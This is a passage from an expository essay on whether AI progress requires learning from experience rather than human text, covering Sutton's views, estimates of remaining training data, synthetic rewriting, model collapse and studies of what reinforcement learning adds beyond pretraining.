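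Only some of this history favours learning from experience. The speech and vision systems learned from large training sets that people had collected, and learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. Go is the clearest case in which a system surpassed human knowledge using data it generated itself. Together, the four cases are good evidence that general methods work better than hand-built knowledge, but weak evidence that human text is a bad source to learn from.

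In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They are a positive example because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation. He expects them to become a negative one because the internet is finite, so relying on human knowledge will eventually hold them back. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after AI reached human level. Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

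### No goal, no ground truth, no surprise

Sutton and Patel began their conversation by discussing whether language models are a sensible place to start. Sutton thinks they are not, for three connected reasons.

Sutton begins by following the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction has no influence on which token comes. That is true of pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he regards mathematics as a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences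 of an action in the physical world.

Sutton also objects that language models have no ground truth, meaning no standard for the right thing to say. Many people who work on language models hope that imitation will give a system a good prior, so that it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. He rejects the term because a prior is an initial belief about what is true or what works, and he argues that pretraining defines neither, since it only records what somebody wrote.

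In practice, this is the weakest of his objections, because a later stage of training can supply the missing standard by rewarding right answers. Habits the model picked up earlier can then help it find those answers, as they did in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments.

Sutton's remaining objection is that nothing surprises a language model. He argues that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that it doesn't change when events turn out differently. Patel replied that pretraining consists of predicting the next token and updating on the surprise. The pretraining error does measure surprise, and the weights do change in response, but the surprise is about the text of a document, not the effects of anything the model did. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed.

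The network that Laskin and colleagues trained on learning histories got better at new tasks even with its weights fixed. Sutton doesn't think this kind of adjustment is enough. Yet he and Silver write in a footnote to their paper that a reinforcement learning system can adapt "by any means", and they give adaptation within the model's input as an example.

Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how much people owe to imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. No single person could work out how to find a seal, catch it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all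 the way to understanding human intelligence. They disagreed about what needs explaining, since copying may be a small part of how an animal learns and still be a large part of how a chemist learns chemistry.

### The big world

Sutton's deeper reason for wanting agents to keep learning is the big world hypothesis, which he and his former student Javed set out in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their statement that in many decision-making problems, the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store everything that might matter, so it has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

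When Patel brought up the example of a new employee, Sutton said it illustrated the big world idea. Nobody can teach her in advance the preferences of the particular people she works with, as opposed to what people like on average, so she has to learn them on the job. He makes the same argument against synthetic data, which he described to Sequoia as "just a big mistake". A program that generates data is small, so the world it describes is small too. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. If someone wants a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, experts must first work out what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for them.

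The conceptual part of the hypothesis is that no agent can hold a complete model of the world, because the world contains other agents, each about as complicated as the learner. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the agent as a computation embedded in its environment. How much an incomplete model hurts performance in practice is an empirical question. So is whether the agent must change its weights to compensate, since a language model, like an employee, can also keep notes.

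*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which different models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If this is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated tasks might cope with the real world immediately. When Sequoia's interviewer pointed out that some companies train their self-driving cars mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must have corrected the simulator repeatedly after comparing it with real roads. In that case, the engineers learned from experience and built what they learned into the simulator.

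### Where Sutton goes further than the joint paper

Sutton takes a softer position in his paper with Silver than he does on his own. The paper says that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and it allows an agent to use a language model's computations when planning. A footnote adds that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people. On this reading, a system could begin with human text, then learn from the consequences of its actions, and treat whatever people tell it as one more observation.

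In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton defines experience as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. Supervised learning doesn't qualify, because it uses special training data that the agent would never come across in ordinary life. He told Patel that trying to do without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". He also said that one could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable learning later, but that this has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to the human knowledge.

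Sutton is also less confident about existing methods. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture he gave in Singapore two months after the joint paper appeared. He predicted that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation", described most existing reinforcement learning algorithms as incapable of continual learning (learning that goes on throughout use), and expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. The forecast doesn't strictly contradict the paper, which calls only the transition imminent, but his remark about algorithms is hard to reconcile with the confidence he and Silver express there in today's technology.

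The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network has already learned. Sutton told Sequoia that this can be fixed. He proposes giving each weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, and continually adding randomly initialised units so that the network stays able to learn. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with such algorithms, because an existing language model hasn't learned how to learn in this way.

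Sutton told Sequoia that the field still lacks systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. This also limits how far AlphaProof supports his argument, because mathematics, like Go, doesn't require a system to learn such a model. Programmers already know how a move changes the board, and Lean computes how a step changes a proof. The chemist has no such program for her compound, so an agent in her laboratory would have to learn how the compound behaves.

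Sutton was milder about prior knowledge in 2026 than he had been with Patel, telling Sequoia that there is nothing wrong with it and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining, provided that the model keeps learning afterwards. Silver has moved away from the joint paper's compromise. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe his new company's planned system as having no pretraining. Sutton expects the question to matter less in time, since developers could copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy keep learning, with another machine's experience as its prior knowledge.

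## Is human data running out?

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told a machine-learning conference that data was "the fossil fuel of AI" and that pretraining would "unquestionably end". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, his reason was that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet.

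Developers are using human text much faster than people wrote it, but training on text doesn't use it up the way burning uses up coal. Human data could run out in two senses. Developers might have too few tokens for the models they want to train, or they might have plenty of tokens from which a strong model would learn nothing new. Silver and Sutton's premise is about the second sense, but most published estimates count tokens.

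### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of how much usable public human text exists comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In 2024 it put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecast with 80% confidence that developers would begin using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, explain the method:

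1. They took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the searchable web.
2. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives some 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number.
3. They kept only 10% to 40% of this, because earlier experiments had found that models do better when developers throw most web text away.
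4. They multiplied what was left by up to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once.

At the middle of these ranges, the 300 trillion consists of roughly 100 trillion different tokens, each counted about three times. The figure excludes images and video, as well as private messages, which are legally awkward to use and scattered among rival companies.

The first version of the paper, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team later pushed the date back because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as good for training as books and papers, or better, and because training on the same text more than once turned out to work. Both findings concern how to use text, so the date depends on technique as well as supply. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* is more optimistic still, predicting that public text will last until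 at least 2027 and saying that a data bottleneck "seems surmountable".

### How much text a large model needs

In 2022, a DeepMind team worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text. The answer was about 20 tokens for each weight. Training also takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. So 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion weights, and training it would take

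6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations.

No known training run comes close to this. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, uses New York Times figures to put the total for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations, about one twenty-seventh as much. Because the network and the text grow together, the text needed rises only with the square root of the computation. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the stock Epoch estimates.

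This is hard to check against real datasets, because the leading companies rarely publish the size of theirs. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and found that dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would also give 58 trillion, though the close agreement is partly luck. Published figures include about 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 and the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

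Developers often go well beyond 20 tokens per weight. A smaller model costs less to run, so if millions of people are going to use it, it can pay to train a smaller network on more text. Meta's Llama 3, in its 70-billion-weight version, used about ten times the standard ratio. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the ratio makes a large difference:

| Tokens per weight | Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
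| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 200 | 0.9 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 540 | 0.56 trillion | 300 trillion |

At Llama 3's ratio, a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would already need more than the roughly 100 trillion different tokens that seem to be available. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the computation total may include reinforcement learning. If half the computation went to reinforcement learning, the text needed would fall by about 30%.

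Human data hasn't run out when counted in tokens, but the limit isn't far off. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 27-fold increase takes about two years, so even developers who keep to the standard ratio would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028. Epoch's 2024 forecast was also centered on 2028, so it is holding up quite well.

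Even then, developers could keep enlarging the network without adding text. Epoch estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off.

### Repeating the text

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small networks for up to 16 epochs, or passes through the same text, and calculated how much fresh text would have given the same result. For example, if two epochs on a billion tokens work as well as one epoch on 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

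A second pass turned out to be worth between 0.87 and 1.02, which is practically as good as new text. The average value of the repeated tokens then fell with every further pass. It reached one half after roughly

2.7 × (training tokens per weight)^0.24

passes, or about five passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. Five passes over 100 trillion different tokens would therefore do the work of 100 + ½ × 400 = 300 trillion fresh ones. This happens to match Epoch's figure, though the networks in this part of the study had at most 361 million weights.

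Training on the same text too many times makes a network worse. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those repeated runs did worse. On a fixed corpus, larger networks reached this point after fewer passes. In a separate set of runs, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. So a developer with a fixed corpus can't rely on enlarging the network and repeating the text indefinitely.

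The usual explanation is that the network starts to memorise the documents and gets worse at predicting new ones. Regularization means changing the training to discourage this. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a network with 257 million weights repeatedly on just 100 million tokens. Much stronger weight decay than usual cut its error on new text from 3.88 to 3.42.

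They then added a second exercise, in which the network had to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. They estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their corpora were several hundred thousand times smaller than the one GPT-6 Astra would have needed, so the gains may be quite different at that size.

### Rewriting the text

A language model can also restate a document in other forms. It could turn the chemist's sentence about cooling into a question and answer, or a row in a table. This adds no new facts about chemistry, but it seems to help a network learn the facts already in the document.

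In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small model to rephrase web pages, rewarding it for good writing and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length. Adding its output to the training data made a given amount of good human text as useful as two to three times that amount alone.

A second paper by the same researchers, Yu and Xiong's *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), reports larger gains. They gave networks only a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule calls for. Whenever a network stopped improving, they retrained the rewriting model to focus on material the network had not yet learned. This made the same human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as plain repetition did. For the two larger networks, of 1.1 and 2 billion weights, rewriting beat training on fresh human text. Yu and Xiong conclude that human text is underused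 rather than exhausted.

The rewriting model may have added extra knowledge, since it started from a model trained on far more text. The rewards for faithfulness discourage this but can't rule it out. Two other experiments do rule it out. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a single corpus throughout. They found pairs of related documents in it, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trained a model to write the second from the first. The model then wrote new documents based on the whole corpus. A network with 3 billion weights learned more from the corpus plus the new documents than from 20 passes over the corpus alone. It also closed a good part of the gap to a network trained on 20 times as much human text.

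In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text and had it rewrite that text as training data for a new network of the same size. The new network did better than the best one trained on the human text alone, at every size up to 3 billion weights.

They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error before anyone trains it:

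error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T the number of human tokens available. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the error that remains at any size. It depends on R because rewrites differ from ordinary text. F is a penalty for repeating the human text.

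When human text was plentiful and a separately trained model did the rewriting, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose with the amount of computation used for training. For general web text, it went from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². A network trained with the larger amount came within 1.1% of the predicted error. On 10 of 16 kinds of text, it also outperformed the model that had written the rewrites, with a tenth of the computation, so a rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit the ability of a model trained on its rewrites. For mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100%. But the rewriting model had trained on better mathematics and code than the human text in the experiment contained, so much of that gain probably came from what it had already learned.

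The largest of these runs used about 1/50,000 as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training run. The experiments are good evidence that a small network still has a lot to learn from a text after one pass, but a much larger network may learn more on the first pass.

### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text can also cause model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, the models get worse quickly, and rare material disappears first. Yu and Xiong designed their faithfulness rewards to avoid this.

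This happens because a sample can miss rare things. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions slow cooling, and that a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand sentences, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none mentions it. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn about slow cooling, and neither can any later model in the series.

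This kind of collapse depends on each generation of text replacing the one before. If developers keep the human documents in the mix, every new model can still learn about slow cooling. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data. Yang and colleagues also kept the human text in their training set, as did Yu and Xiong, who checked that their rewrites preserved the variety of the originals. An automatic checker also helps. AlphaProof could generate any number of bad proofs without learning from them, because Lean rejected them.

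The web itself is harder to keep free of machine-written text, because people publish such text without labelling it. Roberts and colleagues kept most of it out by using only pages archived before 2023. Other developers can do the same, but then they miss whatever people have discovered since.

### What is left to learn

Repeating and rewriting text makes up for a shortage of tokens, but it adds no discoveries. New text also brings smaller and smaller gains. In the scaling law, the error depends on the amount of text, D, through the term B/D^β. With DeepMind's original estimate of β, about 0.28, each doubling of the text removes less than a fifth of that term. However, the error is an average over all tokens, so a sentence giving the cooling rate for growing certain crystals hardly changes it, even though that sentence matters a great deal to somebody who needs those crystals.

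People are also still writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024 alone, about as much as the whole usable stock. Most of it was presumably chat and social media posts. Nobody seems to have measured how much of it would improve a strong model's knowledge of chemistry, so Silver and Sutton's premise remains plausible but untested.

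Developers' purchases give some indication. They pay specialists for material that the web lacks, through companies such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists write difficult problems, model answers and marking schemes. Some also help build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, software, a task and a way to check whether an agent has completed it. The chemist could turn her notebook into one, with the forty failures as background and a marking scheme that gives credit for a sensible forty-first attempt.

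This is human data in a new form. The agent learns from the results of its own attempts, as Silver and Sutton want, but a person has decided what to ask and what counts as success. The work is also laborious. In a November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel contrasted this "schleppy, bespoke process" with how a young researcher picks up a mentor's way of thinking.

In 2024, Epoch noted that leading laboratories spent far more on computation than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That doesn't seem to have happened. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion the year before, while Parekh mentions a $750 billion computing bill in Anthropic's draft share prospectus. The gap is enormous even though the bill presumably covers many years.

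### Was progress from pretraining slowing?

Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data alone was slowing looked reasonable when they made it in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes widespread disappointment with it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5, released that summer, used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

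But a company may stop enlarging its models even while pretraining still works, because something else brings larger gains at the time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributed OpenAI's decision largely to pressure to release quickly. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages of training.

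By November 2025, opinion had become more mixed. Sutskever told Patel that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models, and that companies now seemed to spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He based both claims on what people posted on Twitter, so they are weak evidence. He still regarded the data as "very clearly finite" and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

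Epoch's prediction came true in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 processors. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that there are plans for 400,000. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, this was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra.

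Progress in AI as a whole clearly hasn't slowed, but this doesn't refute Silver and Sutton, because these models also learned from reinforcement learning. The 2026 results do suggest that companies still find pretraining worth a great deal of money, which would be odd if it had stopped producing better models. Measuring how much of the improvement came from pretraining would require comparing the scores of successive base models before any further training, and the leading companies generally don't publish them.

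## Can a model that began with human text go beyond what people know?

A chatbot that answers legal questions better than a chemist and chemistry questions better than a lawyer has gone beyond what each of them knows, though it may offer nothing new to either profession. Going beyond what anyone knows is much harder. Silver and Sutton claimed at one point that agents built around human data can't do it. By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that no person had proved, so this claim could be tested directly.

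### How a copy can beat the people it copies

Suppose many chess players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A network trained to predict their moves learns these percentages. If it picks its own moves in the same proportions, it also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most common move, it finds the best move every time.

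Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25 it reaches 98%. A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players, which cancels out mistakes they don't share.

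Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that a copy needs this vote to outscore the best expert it learned from, at least in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Without the vote, the copy's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's.

They then tried it on real games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the next move, using only games between players rated below a certain limit. The networks received each game as a line of text, with no board and no rules. To rate them, the researchers had each network play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

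At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. But the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than those players. The researchers suspect that its training games weren't varied enough. In positions common enough to compare, the moves varied less when the data included higher-rated players. One can think of a player rated 1,000 as a player rated 1,500 who also makes random mistakes. But players rated 1,500 probably fall short of 2,000 partly because they share misunderstandings, which a vote among them can't correct. If the players in the first example had all made the same blunder 60% of the time, the most common move would always have been wrong.

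The networks were small, and 1,500 is the rating Lichess gives new players. Zhang and colleagues also warned against reading too much into the result. Their networks removed errors, which isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

Some of the same researchers later looked for other ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

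A vote can't help when most people share a misconception, but a network can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. In one version of the experiment, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and the network came close to a perfect score once there were enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. Real text is probably closer to this version, since a chemist is more likely to publish on crystals than on tax law.

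A model that copies people can also combine what different people know. Suppose one expert knows which town a painter was born in and another knows which river runs through that town, but neither can name the river at the painter's birthplace. On questions of this type, a network with a billion weights was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the network wrote down the intermediate step first, it was right more than 60% of the time.

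Some real discoveries might also be of this kind, with half the answer in one field's journals and half in another's. But the network had trained on 80,000 examples of such combinations, and each question needed only two facts. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". So imitation can produce a model that outperforms every individual it learned from and answers some questions by combining what different individuals know, but no model in these experiments invented a method.

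### One attempt or 256

Reinforcement learning might get further, because it can reward a right answer that nobody has written down. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. It trained a base model on problems with checkable answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program rewarded the model when its final answer was correct and in the required format. During training, the model's success rate on a single attempt at problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work.

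A success rate can rise like this for two quite different reasons. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it before, or it may have become reliable at problems it used to solve now and then. To find out which, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. They use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

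pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt and about 92% for 256.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained model always solves 40 and never solves the other 60. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% and the base model solves 1% on average, but with 256 attempts the base model's average rises to about 92% while the trained model's score stays at 40%.

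Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Trained models did better when they had only a few attempts, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others:

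| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23. A version trained by another team solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a check on two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had high probability under the base model, which suggests that the base model could have written them.

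One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting any given answer within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked from an easier school set, and for five of the six from AIME. The pattern also held for programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the result.

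It is less clear that the trained model has gained no new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. The claim that it "could already" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt, and the chemist needs a day to test each cooling rate. Advice that is right 1% of the time would take her about a hundred days of testing. If the advice were right 40% of the time, she would need only two or three days, so for her purposes the trained model has gained a new ability.

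Yue and colleagues trace the limit to the base model's existing tendencies, which let reinforcement learning get started but also confine it. An answer that departs far from them is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to where it began. Imitating a stronger model widened the range more. A network trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly and consistently beat its own base model, however many attempts both had. This complicates a simple contrast between imitation and experience, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly through reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment could overcome the limit, and they cite Silver and Sutton's era of experience as an example of such interaction.

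### Longer training

One reply was that the training had been too short. Later in 2025, a team at Nvidia trained ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and science questions, and took measures to keep the model exploring. They reported that ProRL solved some kinds of puzzle that its starting model could not solve, no matter how many attempts it had.

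*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then compared ProRL with its starting model on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. Four of the paper's eight authors had worked on ProRL. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

The puzzles show both effects. In graph colouring, the player has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On one hard set of these puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On three other sets of puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. So ProRL's developers were right that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems, but it did so rarely, and the model lost the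 ability to solve a larger number. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, which may explain some of the losses.

The comparison is less damaging to reinforcement learning than it looks. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 problems with 8,192 attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved 25. But a program that guessed at random would probably hit all 30 answers with that many attempts, so a lead of three means little. The starting model had also already learned some of what reinforcement learning can teach from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures only what further training added.

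### Rewards at random

*Spurious Rewards* raised doubts about how much some models learn from rewards. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain from them must already have been in the model.

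The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can shift a token's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, but the limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so the model gradually drifts toward what it already tended to write.

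Qwen 2.5 tended to write short computer programs when reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that included code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards, and accuracy rose with it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the training activates memorised answers to test problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several studies of this type reported base-model scores that were too low because of how the researchers had prompted the models. A trained model should at least beat a base model that has been shown a few examples, since showing examples requires no training.

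On any of these accounts, a large jump in score can come mostly from what the model had already learned in pretraining. This doesn't settle where R1-Zero's improvement came from, because DeepSeek started from a different model, and random rewards did little or nothing for the Llama and Olmo models in the same experiments.

### Problems just out of reach

Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard for them to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by making all the data themselves. They pretrained networks with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that took between 2 and 10 operations to solve. Then they applied reinforcement learning and gave the networks up to 128 attempts at problems of various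 lengths. They counted an answer only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but not the success rate within 128 attempts, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found with real models. On longer problems, the success rate within 128 attempts rose by as much as 42 percentage points when the researchers trained the network on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base network could solve only occasionally. This training even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base network had almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard brought little or no such gain.

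This largely reconciles the two sides. Standard mathematics and coding tests cover material that the model already learned in pretraining, so reinforcement learning has little new to add. Greater reliability can also give a model a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It solves a 10-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in a million. If training on 10-step problems raises its reliability to 90% a step, it will solve the 20-step problem 12% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were out of reach in practice. Developers can then repeat the process with longer problems. AlphaProof did something similar when it practised on variations of an Olympiad problem until it could prove the original.

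Reinforcement learning still needs some basis in the pretraining data. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Although half of the reinforcement learning problems used the new setting, the network failed to learn it when it had been absent from pretraining or had made up only 0.1% of the data. When the new setting made up 1% of the data, all of it very simple problems, the network learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting. One per cent is a large share, since most branches of chemistry surely make up far less of the web. Larger networks may need less, but the experiment didn't test this.

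In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins: how often the model already produces a complete solution, and how well it carries out each step separately. If complete solutions are reasonably frequent, training can make them common. If the model knows the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach it the combination. Qu describes an experiment in which other researchers taught a model to apply functions f and g separately, without showing it f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and the model could also combine functions in new settings.

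But knowing the steps isn't always enough. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every step reliably and still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. Here, too, imitating a modest number of worked examples of the combination allowed them to start learning from experience.

The ceiling that Yue and colleagues measured may partly reflect the usual order of training, in which a model imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) instead applied reinforcement learning directly to versions of a model saved partway through pretraining. As Qu summarises the results, this could improve performance whether the model had one attempt at a problem or many. When the model imitated worked solutions first, reinforcement learning mainly made it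 more consistent.

### New mathematics

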